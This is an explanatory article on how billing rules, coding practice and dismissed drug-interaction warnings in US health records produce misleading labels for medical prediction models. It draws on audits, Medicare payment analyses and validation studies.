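# Clinical documentation artifacts as misleading training labels for medical models

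## How a health record becomes a training label

An electronic health record is a hospital's or medical practice's file of what its staff observe, order, do and bill for a patient. Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol reported in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2019) that nine in ten US hospitals kept such files in government-certified software by 2019. Developers use these files in bulk to train models that estimate which patients will die in hospital, develop an infection or need readmission. For each past patient, the developer supplies some inputs (age, laboratory results, drugs) and the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the answers.

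The right answer usually comes from the record too, because nobody can go back and examine the patients. The *target* is the fact about a patient, or the decision, that the developer wants the model to predict. The *label* is the recorded value used as the right answer in training. If nobody recorded the target, the developer uses a related recorded value instead, called a *proxy label*.

A *documentation artifact* is an entry that results from how people write, bill or click through records rather than from the patient's condition. If the training labels contain artifacts, the model learns to predict them. The usual accuracy test won't reveal this, because it compares the model's predictions with labels that contain the same kinds of artifacts. Most research on the problem comes from the United States, where payment and reporting rules strongly influence what staff write, so its numbers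 may not apply in other countries.

### What one hospital stay leaves behind

Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe a research database covering 431,231 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. They plot one stay in detail. The patient entered intensive care after a cardiac arrest, moved to a general ward, had an operation, returned to intensive care as planned and eventually went home.

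Physicians write the notes, partly under legal deadlines. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020), the federal agency that runs the main US public insurance programs, requires a medical history and physical examination in the record within 24 hours of admission. It also requires a discharge summary and gives the hospital 30 days after discharge to enter the final diagnosis and complete the record. Under the same rule, the record must "justify admission and continued hospitalization", support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. A progress note therefore serves both colleagues, who need to know how the patient is doing, and insurers and inspectors, who need to know why the patient was in the hospital.

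Nurses and monitors record vital signs so that staff can watch the patient. Each bedside entry in the Boston data includes both the time the measurement applies to and the time staff validated it. Frequent readings exist only for the days in intensive care. This patient's temperature readings are most frequent at the start of the stay because staff were deliberately controlling body temperature. The amount of data depends on the treatment as well as the illness, and a gap in the readings doesn't mean that the temperature was normal.

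A clinician's order for a drug, scan or test is a request, and the Boston database stores orders separately from records of what was done. On the fifth day, this patient had two active prescriptions for heparin, a blood thinner, while a different table listed the doses that nurses gave. That table comes from a system the hospital introduced between 2014 and 2016, in which nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug. A "received heparin" label could be built from either table, and the two may disagree.

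Laboratories send test results to the clinicians who ordered them. The research copy of these results also differs from what clinicians saw at the time. For bacterial cultures, the laboratory typically reports interim findings to the ward, but the database holds only the final interpretation.

Some orders trigger a warning, for instance about two drugs that interact. The clinician can change the order or *override* the warning by dismissing it and proceeding. The software can log the override automatically, and the clinician may only click once. Colicchio and colleagues describe the warnings as excessive and frequently ignored. The tables that Johnson and colleagues list include no log of warnings, so a researcher who wants to study overrides generally has to get the data from inside a hospital.

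Diagnosis codes, which come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), are added to the record last. In Boston, trained coders assign up to 39 of them per stay after reading the signed notes. The codes are mainly for billing, but the federal rule also requires a coding system that lets staff retrieve records by diagnosis for studies of care. In most Canadian emergency departments, according to *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*, a physician writes the diagnosis in words and a classification specialist later translates it into a code. Coding also involves discretion. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, a second physician recoded the same records from scratch and found as many diagnoses as the first, but the two agreed only moderately on which codes to use.

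### Turning the record into a right answer

In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, to describe how patient data reaches a model. Staff and devices first record data in the hospital's databases. An engineer then copies the data into simpler tables, and a researcher reshapes those tables into rows that an algorithm can read. Each step can make the data a less accurate record of the patient's condition.

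The researcher creates the label while reshaping the records into training data, often with a one-line rule such as *pneumonia = any pneumonia code on this stay*. The rule marks every stay with such a code as 1 and every other stay as 0. It can label 400,000 admissions with little effort and without a doctor reading any of the records.

Suppose a patient arrives breathless, and the team suspects pneumonia and starts antibiotics. The cause turns out to be heart failure, but the suspicion stays in the notes and a pneumonia code goes on the bill. Suppose a second patient does have pneumonia, but the notes mention only a shadow on the X-ray and a course of antibiotics, and the coder assigns no pneumonia code. A label taken from the billing codes would be wrong for both patients. Albu and colleagues list the first error among the known faults of codes, since a code may record a diagnosis the doctors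 considered rather than the one they reached. They also warn that coders may leave out or overstate conditions. Someone with clinical knowledge also has to decide which codes count as pneumonia, because a disease typically has several.

Codes also don't usually record when a diagnosis was made, so Albu and colleagues consider them generally unsuitable for predicting acute events during a hospital stay. For example, if doctors diagnose pneumonia on day two and a model makes its prediction on day three, its inputs already include the antibiotics prescribed for it, and the model merely detects a diagnosis the staff have made. This is a form of *label leakage*, in which information about the answer reaches the model's inputs and inflates its measured accuracy.

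Developers can instead use *chart review*, in which trained readers go through the full record and judge whether the condition was present. This takes a great deal of labor, and the readers make mistakes. Developers can also compute the outcome from measurements, using a published clinical definition. This gives the event a time and applies one standard to every patient, but it fails where staff didn't record the measurements. The Leuven team, which was predicting bloodstream infections related to central venous catheters, needed laboratory, microbiology, vital-sign and imaging data to apply the official definition in full.

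### Three ways for a label to be wrong

*Random label error* is error whose rate depends only on the true answer, not on the patient, clinician or hospital. For example, a software fault might delete one pneumonia code in fifty, on every ward and for every kind of patient.

*Systematic label error* is error whose rate varies with the patient, the clinician, the hospital or the payment rule. In an example from Albu and colleagues, staff may check for delirium consistently after surgery but only occasionally in other patients, so a delirium label misses far more of the cases unrelated to surgery.

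*Specification error* is the gap between the target the builders intend and the label the model learns to predict. For example, if the builders want to predict pneumonia that begins in hospital but label every stay that has a pneumonia code as positive, they also include patients who arrived with pneumonia. This error would remain even if every code were accurate.

Real records contain plenty of systematic variation. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* found that 66.8% of codes were accurate in four public emergency departments in Tasmania, where clinicians choose the codes themselves. Accuracy differed markedly between hospitals, and the study could not explain why. Individual doctors differ even more. Peek and Rodrigues (2018), in *Three controversies in health data science*, cite a study of primary care physicians who updated the patient's list of current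 problems at anywhere from 5% to 60% of visits. A model that takes its labels from such lists will learn something about which doctor the patient saw as well as about diseases. Random error seems easier to handle because a large enough dataset might average it out, but the extent to which it does is disputed.

### Measuring the damage

Checking how good a label is requires comparing it with a better source, most often chart review. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 stays, 100 of which truly involved pneumonia.

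| | Chart review: pneumonia | Chart review: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia code present | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| No pneumonia code | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the label marks as cases, here 60 of 100, or 60%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of marked cases that are true cases, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Overall agreement is 94% despite these lower figures, because most patients don't have pneumonia and the label is correct for nearly all of them.

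PPV also depends on how common the disease is. If the same coding habits applied to a group in which only 1% had pneumonia, 1,000 stays would yield about 6 correct codes and 22 false ones, and PPV would drop to roughly 21%. Sensitivity can also vary widely, from 36% to 94% in validation studies of heart attack codes. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* links this range to the definition of a heart attack and to whether researchers looked at primary or secondary diagnoses.

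Developers usually report a model's performance as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model that has learned the pneumonia label perfectly gives every coded stay a 1 and every other stay a 0. A developer who evaluates it only against the codes would report an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC for identifying patients who actually had pneumonia is about 0.79. The 100 true cases and 900 true non-cases form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 880 = 52,800 of them correctly, ties on 36,400 and gets 800 backwards, which gives (52,800 + 18,200) / 90,000.

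### An old warning about reuse

Concern about this kind of reuse predates current models. In a 1991 editorial, *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*, the Dutch researcher Johan van der Lei proposed what he called the first law of medical informatics, which Peek and Rodrigues give as "data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected". He argued that people easily misread health data outside the setting that produced them.

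Taken literally, the law would have ruled out van der Lei's own work. For his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991), he built a program that read general practitioners' electronic records and commented on their treatment of high blood pressure. He concluded that the records held enough information for substantial criticism, but he asked for "utmost care". For example, anyone who uses billing data to count diseases has to consider how the money attached to a diagnosis may have changed its frequency.

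Van der Lei's second concern was that a medical record mainly holds "what I did" and not "why I did it". A doctor who prescribes a beta-blocker to an anxious patient with high blood pressure may be treating either condition, or both. Van der Lei tested this by having a specialist comment on five patients' records. The treating doctor found more than half of the 48 comments relevant. When he rejected one, the most common reason was that the specialist had misunderstood his intentions or reasoning. The sample was too small to prove much, but 28 years later Colicchio and colleagues made the same complaint, that software can link a drug to a problem but doesn't capture why the clinician chose that drug.

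The reply to van der Lei is mostly about scale. Peek and Rodrigues, who set out both sides, point to the very large datasets, very long follow-up and very low cost that care records allow. They cite an Australian study that linked the health records of 10.9 million people to cancer and death registers and found 24% more cancer among people who had had CT scans. They concede that undiagnosed cancers may have prompted some of the scans, but no trial could have followed so many people for so long. Similarly, a developer who wants hundreds of thousands of labeled patients can find them only in care records.

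In practice the reply has won. The European Health Data Space, a European Union regulation, now provides a legal framework for what *Guideline for secondary use of health records* defines as use beyond the original purpose of collection. Permission to reuse an entry doesn't alter the purpose that shaped it, however, and four documentation artifacts show what that purpose can do to a label:

- Hospitals write diagnosis codes largely to get paid, so the codes can change when the payment rules do, with no change in the patients.
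- An override shows that a clinician went past a warning, which is weak evidence of what the clinician thought about it.
- Copy-forward, the habit of starting a new note from an earlier one, puts old findings under a new date.
- A default value stays in the record unless someone changes it, and a required field gets an answer because the software won't continue without one.

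## Diagnosis codes written for payment, from 1983

Until 1983, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, paid hospitals according to their costs. A hospital that delivered more services received more money, and the diagnosis on the bill had little effect. On October 1, 1983, Medicare switched to a fixed price for each stay, calculated from the diagnosis codes.

Before 1983, diagnosis codes were mainly a research tool. The *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), an audit by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, reports that a federal statistics center had sponsored them for studies of illness and death. A coder's choice between two similar codes barely affected the totals in those studies, but after 1983 it could change how much a hospital was paid.

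### How a diagnosis becomes a price

The price depends on the *diagnosis-related group* (DRG), a category of hospital stays that need similar amounts of care on average. Researchers at Yale designed DRGs to monitor the quality and use of hospital care. As a way of paying hospitals, DRGs went from an experiment in a handful of hospitals to national policy in three years, according to *DRG Payment and the Use of Medical Technology*. In the 1980s a Medicare bill went through these steps:

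1. At discharge, the attending physician wrote down the principal diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses and any procedures, and signed a statement that they were correct. The principal diagnosis is the condition that, after study, turns out to be chiefly responsible for the admission.
2. The medical records department translated the physician's words into ICD codes.
3. The billing department entered up to five diagnosis codes and three procedure codes on the claim.
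4. A Medicare contractor ran the claim through a program called GROUPER, which chose the DRG from the codes and from the patient's age, sex, complications and status at discharge.
5. Medicare multiplied the DRG's weight by the hospital's payment rate.

In 1983 the weight was 6.8527 for one type of heart valve operation and 0.2071 for cancer aftercare. At the 1985 urban average rate of $2,972 for a stay of weight 1, Medicare would have paid about $20,400 for the valve operation and $620 for the aftercare. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence in US hospitals today.

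The principal diagnosis matters most for payment, so hospitals have a reason to put the best-paid plausible condition first. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) give the example of a patient whose heart failure has caused respiratory failure. Heart failure should come first, and a coder who reverses the two makes a "resequencing" error. They write that most such errors aren't deliberate.

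Secondary diagnoses can also raise the payment, because some DRGs are reserved for patients with complications. This encourages hospitals to look for a complication that qualifies. Once one has moved the stay into the better-paid group, a second usually adds nothing to the payment, and neither does a chronic illness that doesn't affect the group. The claim had only five spaces for diagnoses, so these were the obvious conditions to leave off. The same payment rule encouraged both *upcoding*, which means assigning a better-paid code than the patient's condition supports, and *undercoding*, which means leaving out or understating conditions the patient has.

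### "DRG creep" and the early audits

In 1981, before the national program began, Donald Simborg published a case report of "DRG creep", which he called "a new phenomenon that is expected to occur". The inspector general later used the term for improper coding that raises a hospital's revenue, such as coding a disease the patient doesn't have, and used "optimization" for the legal practice of choosing the better-paid of two diagnoses that both qualify as principal. Both practices make the codes depend on payment rates.

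The first national check used Medicare stays from 1985. Records specialists recoded 7,050 charts from 239 hospitals and compared the results with what the hospitals had billed. The DRG was wrong in 20.8% of cases. Hsia, Krushat and Fagan reported in their 1988 article on the audit that 61.7% of the errors favored the hospital, whereas earlier studies had found about as many errors in one direction as the other. The errors raised the average hospital's case-mix index, which is the average DRG weight of its patients, by 1.9%. The inspector general estimated the overpayment at $308 million for the year.

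HHS OIG's *National DRG Validation Study Update* repeated the review on 2,451 stays from 1988, with coders who couldn't see the original codes. The error rate had fallen to 14.7%, and 50.7% of the errors favored the hospital. The inspector general declared that DRG creep had been eliminated.

Physicians caused 63.2% of the errors by writing down the wrong diagnosis or leaving out a complication, and most of those errors cost the hospital money. Billing departments caused another 26.6% by putting the wrong diagnosis first, and two-thirds of those errors earned the hospital money. The inspector general suggested that physicians had become cautious because they had to sign for their diagnoses, while billing staff identified more closely with the hospital's finances.

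Nationally, overpayments of about $2.66 billion and underpayments of about $2.59 billion nearly cancelled out, so the errors had little net effect on Medicare's budget. But one stay in seven still had the wrong DRG, which matters for a model trained on the codes. Both audits counted only errors that changed the DRG, so they left out wrong codes that didn't affect payment but would still be wrong labels for a model predicting those diseases.

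### Paying by the complexity of a visit

For office visits, US doctors report a code for how complex the visit was, and higher levels pay more. The codes come from Current Procedural Terminology, a list of medical services separate from the ICD. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how coders choose the level by grading the problems addressed, the data reviewed and the risk of complications, each as straightforward, low, moderate or high. The visit gets the highest level that at least two of the three grades reach. A stable chronic illness counts as a low-complexity problem and a worsening one as moderate, so a few words in the note can change the payment.

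Doctors have reason to code up for the higher price and to code down to avoid an audit or a fraud case. Nassar and colleagues cite evidence of both. The inspector general estimated that 42% of Medicare's visit claims in 2010 had the wrong code, and a study in Florida estimated that doctors billed nearly 9% of primary care visits, or 2.6 million a year, at too low a level.

Even without either pressure, the right level is often unclear. Nassar and colleagues at the software company Oracle Health asked an in-house expert to recode 117 real visits that a professional coder had already checked. The expert chose the same code for 52 of them, or 44%. The sample is small, codes one level apart count as a disagreement, and we can't tell from a disagreement which coder was right. Still, a model that reproduced the professional coder's labels perfectly would have matched the expert on fewer than half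 of these visits.

### Medicare Advantage: paying for coded illness

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare, rewards added diagnoses most directly. It enrolled 55% of eligible people in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual review by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member and raises it if the member's diagnosis codes predict higher costs. A formula combines the codes with facts such as age and sex to produce a risk score, where 1 is average.

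*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure whose insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average member. His age, sex and two illnesses give him a raw score of 1.034. The insurer then searches his records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which adds 0.186 and brings the raw score to 1.220. Medicare divides raw scores by 1.067 to keep the average at 1, then cuts them by 5.9% to offset heavier coding. After these adjustments, the obesity code raises his score from 0.912 to 1.076 and the insurer's yearly payment from $10,943 to $12,911, an increase of 18%.

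Doctors treating patients in traditional Medicare have no such reason to record obesity. They need only the codes that support the services on the bill, so a condition that nobody treated that day may go uncoded. The government also fits the risk formula to traditional Medicare patients. If Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses than these doctors do, the insurers' members appear sicker than they would in the traditional program.

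MedPAC estimates that risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and 4% higher after the 5.9% cut to the scores. This difference in *coding intensity* accounts for $22 billion of the $76 billion more that Medicare will spend on people in Medicare Advantage than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Most of the rest is because Medicare Advantage tends to attract people who cost less than their scores predict.

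The insurers' side disputes the size of the coding effect. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by government staff that put it at only 1.5% to 2%. KFF's explanation suggests that this estimate doesn't refute MedPAC's larger one. The staff estimated the effect as if a newer risk formula, which counts some heavily coded conditions differently, had applied in 2022. MedPAC's figure is for 2026, and coding intensity has tended to grow each year.

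Variation between insurers matters as much for a model as the average does. MedPAC found that in 2024 eight insurers had coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans below the level that the standard cut corrects for. Labels taken from these codes therefore have systematic errors that depend on the patient's insurer.

### Diagnoses without matching care

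Medicare Advantage insurers have two ways to add diagnoses that no doctor put on a bill. They can arrange a health risk assessment, often a visit to the member's home, which records conditions whether or not anyone treats them that year. They can also search members' medical records for codes to add. Insurers call this a chart review, but its aim differs from that of the chart reviews researchers use to test labels. KFF found that insurers' chart reviews raised the payment for one member in six. MedPAC found that the two methods together account for about half of the difference in coding intensity, according to a letter to the government from Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that works on health policy.

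HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Questionable Use of Health Risk Assessments* searched 2022 data for diagnoses that appeared on a health risk assessment but on no record of any other service that year. Those diagnoses, including ones from insurers' chart reviews linked to an assessment, brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion in payments for 2023. According to AHA's summary, *OIG report finds insurers collected billions* (2024), either the diagnoses were wrong or people with serious illnesses went without care. A developer who used these codes as labels couldn't tell from the billing data which was true, and would be teaching the model that a patient with no tests, drugs or visits for a disease is a typical case of it.

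Acute stroke is easier to check, because a patient having one would normally go to a hospital. HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) examined stroke codes that appeared on a physician's record with no matching hospital record in the same year. According to LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*, the auditors sampled 97 members and found that the medical records supported none of the codes. The auditors chose suspicious cases, so the result doesn't mean all stroke codes are false.

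Many of these patients had probably had a stroke in an earlier year. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), a law firm's summary of earlier audits, says that such patients typically should have received a "history of" code, which doesn't raise the payment. A label built from the acute code would therefore give the wrong dates for strokes, and a model meant to predict new strokes would learn in part to recognize people who had already had one.

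Insurers add these codes to the data they send to the government, not necessarily to the hospital's own file, so the problem is likely to be worse for models trained on insurance claims than for those trained on hospital records.

### Errors with no money behind them

Payment explains only some of the errors. O'Malley and colleagues trace the rest by following the patient from admission to discharge and the paperwork from the doctor's notes to the final code.

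Even a careful coder can't produce a reliable label when the diagnosis itself is uncertain. A transient ischemic attack is a brief, stroke-like episode that resolves within 24 hours, and when O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm it. Doctors who judged the same patients agreed only 57% of the time.

The paperwork introduces further errors. One doctor may write "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another "cerebrovascular accident" about the same patient, and these phrases lead to different codes even though both are correct. Coders also vary. In a 1985 study that O'Malley and colleagues cite, 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing that someone would check their work, and all of them differed on at least one item in more than half of the records. Gan and colleagues cite a review of 32 British studies in which coders' median accuracy was 83.2%, ranging from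 50% to 98%, although the studies defined accuracy differently. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* reports that the people checking codes from the Tasmanian emergency departments mentioned earlier agreed with each other on the codes' accuracy only 69.3% of the time.

O'Malley and colleagues expect codes to be most accurate when the disease has a clear definition and visible signs, the physician documents it well, an experienced coder sees the whole chart, and the code isn't new. They also consider codes better for counting how many people have a disease than for counting new cases, because identifying a case as new requires knowing that the patient had no earlier one. This is a drawback for medical prediction, which usually targets something that hasn't happened yet.

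### Checking codes against scans and blood tests

Edward Livingston and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked hernia codes against medical images. UCLA Health's *Reliance on administrative billing codes to track medical conditions* reports that they started with 1.36 million patients and found images for 28,600 who had a hernia code. The images confirmed a hernia in 10,234 of them, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 36%. The PPV was 44% for hernias of the abdominal wall, 34% for the diaphragm and 32% for the groin.

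The researchers suspect that the code records what the doctor first thought was wrong and stays there after a scan rules it out, as with the breathless patient coded for pneumonia. The payment rules make this plausible, since the claim needs a diagnosis that supports the service and nobody earns anything by correcting it later. Hernia codes in general may be more reliable than the 36% suggests. Doctors can often feel a groin hernia and may order a scan mainly when they are unsure, so doubtful cases could be overrepresented among patients with images.

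The hernia study tested only whether coded patients had the disease. Blood tests can also reveal cases the codes missed, and they allow comparisons between hospitals. Researchers used them to study about 244,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022 at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, and at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital and Stanford's adult hospital in Palo Alto, California. They chose seven conditions that a laboratory value can define: acute kidney injury, high potassium, low blood sugar, low sodium, anemia, low platelets, and low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell). For each admission, they compared a label based on the test result with one based on the diagnosis codes.

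On average, the codes had a sensitivity of only about 20%. False positives were rare, as only about 2% of admissions without the abnormality had a code for it. Sensitivity was low partly because hospital coders are supposed to add a secondary diagnosis only if it needed evaluation, treatment, extra monitoring or a longer stay, and a slightly low sodium level may need none of these. A developer who relied on the codes to predict low sodium would still miss most cases.

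For all seven conditions, the odds that an admission was coded for it were higher at the children's hospital in Palo Alto than at the other, from 2.2 times as high for low neutrophils to 18.4 times as high for high potassium. Palo Alto tested more often, and test results differed somewhat between the hospitals, but the rates of abnormal results were much closer than the rates of codes, so test results didn't explain the gap.

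Across wards, the codes also matched abnormal results more closely in Palo Alto than in Toronto. The rank correlations in Palo Alto were between 0.51 and 0.87, where 1 would mean that both measures put the wards in exactly the same order. In Toronto they were between 0.01 and 0.36, so the codes were a poor guide even to which wards had the most cases. If a developer pooled the two hospitals' data, a model could improve its score by identifying which hospital a child was in.

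The comparison can't establish that American billing caused the difference, because the hospitals are in different countries and may also differ in their record software and in how engineers processed the data. It does show that hospital-dependent label error can be very large.

### Codes with no support in the public notes

Researchers without access to a hospital's private data often use MIMIC, the public Boston database described earlier, and many train models to predict its diagnosis codes from its notes. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for a passage supporting each of 1.77 million code assignments in MIMIC-IV. It found no supporting passage for 20.6% of them.

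The main reason some codes appear unsupported is that the hospital's coders worked from the whole chart, while Zhang and colleagues used publicly released discharge summaries. If an operation report mentioned a complication and the summary didn't, the code may be right even though its evidence is missing from the release. The language model may also have overlooked some evidence, so 20.6% is only an estimate of the unsupported share.

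Human coders had a similar problem with an older version of the database. For *MDACE* (2023), professional coders re-coded 302 hospital stays and marked the text that justified each code. Fewer than half of the codes overlapped with the originals. More than 37% of the stays had no operation notes, which accounted for a third of the missing hospital codes. Coding rules had also changed since the original coding.

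An unsupported MIMIC code may be a correct label attached to incomplete input. The stroke codes that failed the inspector general's audit, by contrast, were probably wrong, because the auditors had the medical records and found no support for the codes in them. Even a correct MIMIC code causes trouble in training when the input text contains no evidence for it. The model can then lower its error only by relying on whatever tends to accompany the code, such as the patient's age or the type of operation.

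### Fuller coding or upcoding?

Hospitals and insurers make a serious argument that more codes can mean more accurate records. Hospitals were leaving out real illnesses long before DRGs. An Institute of Medicine study from that period found that Medicare claims correctly noted whether the patient had other illnesses for only 74.5% of discharges. The errors occurred mostly because hospitals hadn't fully reviewed the record. If payment gives hospitals a reason to read charts properly, a rise in codes may correct these omissions. MedPAC lists both more complete documentation and fraud as causes of higher coding intensity in Medicare Advantage, and says that the available data often can't separate the causes.

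The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, argues in AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is aging and simpler cases have moved to outpatient care. The fact sheet was written after insurers claimed that AI documentation tools had inflated hospitals' coding. It cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. That evidence is weak by itself, because the index is calculated from the codes and would rise whether patients got sicker or hospitals coded more.

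Separating those explanations requires going back to the charts. For *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) had coders re-read a national sample of 7,887 Medicare charts to explain why the index rose between 1986 and 1987. About two-thirds of the rise came from more complex cases. The rest came mostly from more complete coding and partly from changes to the GROUPER program. Their follow-up, *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), attributed only half of the next year's rise to real change. These results at least partly support the hospitals' account for the 1980s, but they don't settle the question for today's hospitals or for Medicare Advantage.

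A count of codes can't show whether coding became more accurate either. In the invented pneumonia example from earlier, 100 of 1,000 stays involved pneumonia, and the hospital coded pneumonia for 80 stays, 60 of them correctly. Suppose the payment for pneumonia rises and the hospital now codes it for 120 stays. If the 40 new codes all go to patients it used to miss, sensitivity rises from 60% to 100% and PPV from 75% to 83%. If they all go to patients without pneumonia, sensitivity stays at 60% and PPV falls to 50%. The number of codes rises by half in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking whether the newly coded patients have the disease.

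Chart review can show whether a patient has the coded condition, provided the reviewers don't know the original codes or what they paid. But doctors know that payment depends on their notes, so the notes aren't fully independent of the payment rule. Measurements made for reasons other than payment are better evidence where they exist. Height and weight would show whether the man in KFF's example is morbidly obese. If he is, the extra code corrects an omission, even though it also earns the insurer nearly $2,000. A hospital record or brain scan from the right year would show whether an acute stroke code is correct. Treatment is a weaker check, because a patient can have a disease that nobody treats.

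From 2027, Medicare will stop counting diagnoses that come only from insurers' chart reviews and aren't linked to a visit. Fiedler (2026), commenting on the proposal, cites estimates that such diagnoses raised average risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. KFF warns that insurers may respond by linking more of these diagnoses to visits. If the codes disappear once they no longer pay, that will show that insurers were recording them for payment, but not that they were false, because insurers would also have little reason to look for true diagnoses that don't pay.

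Even if every added code is correct, adding codes changes what the label measures. If a hospital coded 60% of its pneumonia cases one year and nearly all of them the next, a model trained on both years would learn that pneumonia had become much more common. The developer would need to know when the payment rules changed and either train on one period or correct the labels from the other.

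## Dismissed warnings as records of clinical judgement, from the 2000s

An override records only that a warning appeared and the clinician went ahead with the order. That is much less information than a diagnosis code gives, since a code at least names a disease. Developers have used overrides as labels anyway, mostly to find warnings that the software could stop showing.

Hospitals have millions of overrides to learn from. The federal program that paid US hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records required the software to check for drug interactions. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, note that this check had weaker evidence behind it than others, such as adjusting doses to kidney function, but was simple to install. Other warnings followed. At one New York health system, the number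 of different alerts that interrupt clinicians grew from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018.

### What a click stores

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The ordering software checks the new drug against the patient's medication list, using a database of known interactions that the hospital usually buys from a vendor. The database lists this pair because the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, so the software shows a warning on the ordering screen. Warnings that nobody can override are rare, even for severe interactions, and a doctor who overrides one can often pick a reason from a list.

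The software logs the warning, the doctor's response and any reason given. A researcher can then turn the log into labels with a rule such as *overridden = not useful*. This rule uses the override as a proxy label for whether the warning deserved the doctor's attention.

The doctor in this example might think the warning is wrong, or accept the bleeding risk because the infection is worse. The doctor might also plan to test the patient's clotting more often, or might not have read the warning at all. The log shows the same override in all four cases. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, gives duplicate messages and bad timing as other possible causes, and warns against equating overrides with inattention or unsafe care.

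The reason the doctor picks should help to tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues collected a year of drug interaction warnings from ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 2.8 million of 3.1 million warnings, or 91%, and gave a listed reason for 71% of the overrides. The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 groups, of which these seven matter most here:

| Group of reasons | Times chosen | Example from a site's list | Does "not useful" fit? |
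|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | No, the clinician treats the risk as real |
| Not clinically significant | 411,782 | "Inaccurate warning" | Yes, if the clinician is right |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 365,734 | "No good alternative" | Unclear, the clinician may have known the risk already |
| Patient tolerated previously | 117,923 | "Patient tolerated before" | Usually |
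| Dose adjusted | 101,593 | "Have adjusted or will adjust dose" | No |
| Not related to drug interactions | 84,911 | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | Impossible to tell |
| Agreement, though overridden | 11,969 | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | No |

Only about one in five override reasons amounts to a claim that the warning didn't matter. In the largest group, the clinician promises a later action, which they usually have to order separately and may forget. Some of the systems didn't let the doctor cancel the older drug from within the warning window. A doctor who agreed with the warning but preferred the new drug had to override it and then remember to cancel the old one, so labelling that override "not useful" records the opposite of what the doctor thought.

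The reasons clinicians give for dismissing warnings are unreliable. Seven of the ten sites offered reasons that couldn't apply to a drug interaction, often because they used one list for every kind of warning. Clinicians chose these reasons tens of thousands of times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get on with the order, as people do with other required fields. Three-quarters of the reasons came from the two sites that required one, so the totals partly reflect what those two sites put on their lists.

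Later lists of override reasons haven't solved this. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction warnings, and that in 60% of the reasons they gave, they said they would monitor the patient or change the dose. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* covers nine US outpatient pharmacies in late 2024, where 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 warnings in three months. They chose "Clinician Reviewed" from four buttons 89.4% of the time, which records almost nothing beyond the click itself.

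### How often the override was right

Judging whether a warning deserved dismissal requires chart review. In research published in 2014, a team studied 2,004,069 outpatient medication orders, which had triggered 157,483 warnings. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. The most common warnings were about duplicate drugs (33.1%), allergies (16.8%) and drug interactions (15.8%). The team then reviewed 600 of the overrides, using criteria for each type of warning that they had revised until they all agreed. On average, they judged 53% of these overrides appropriate.

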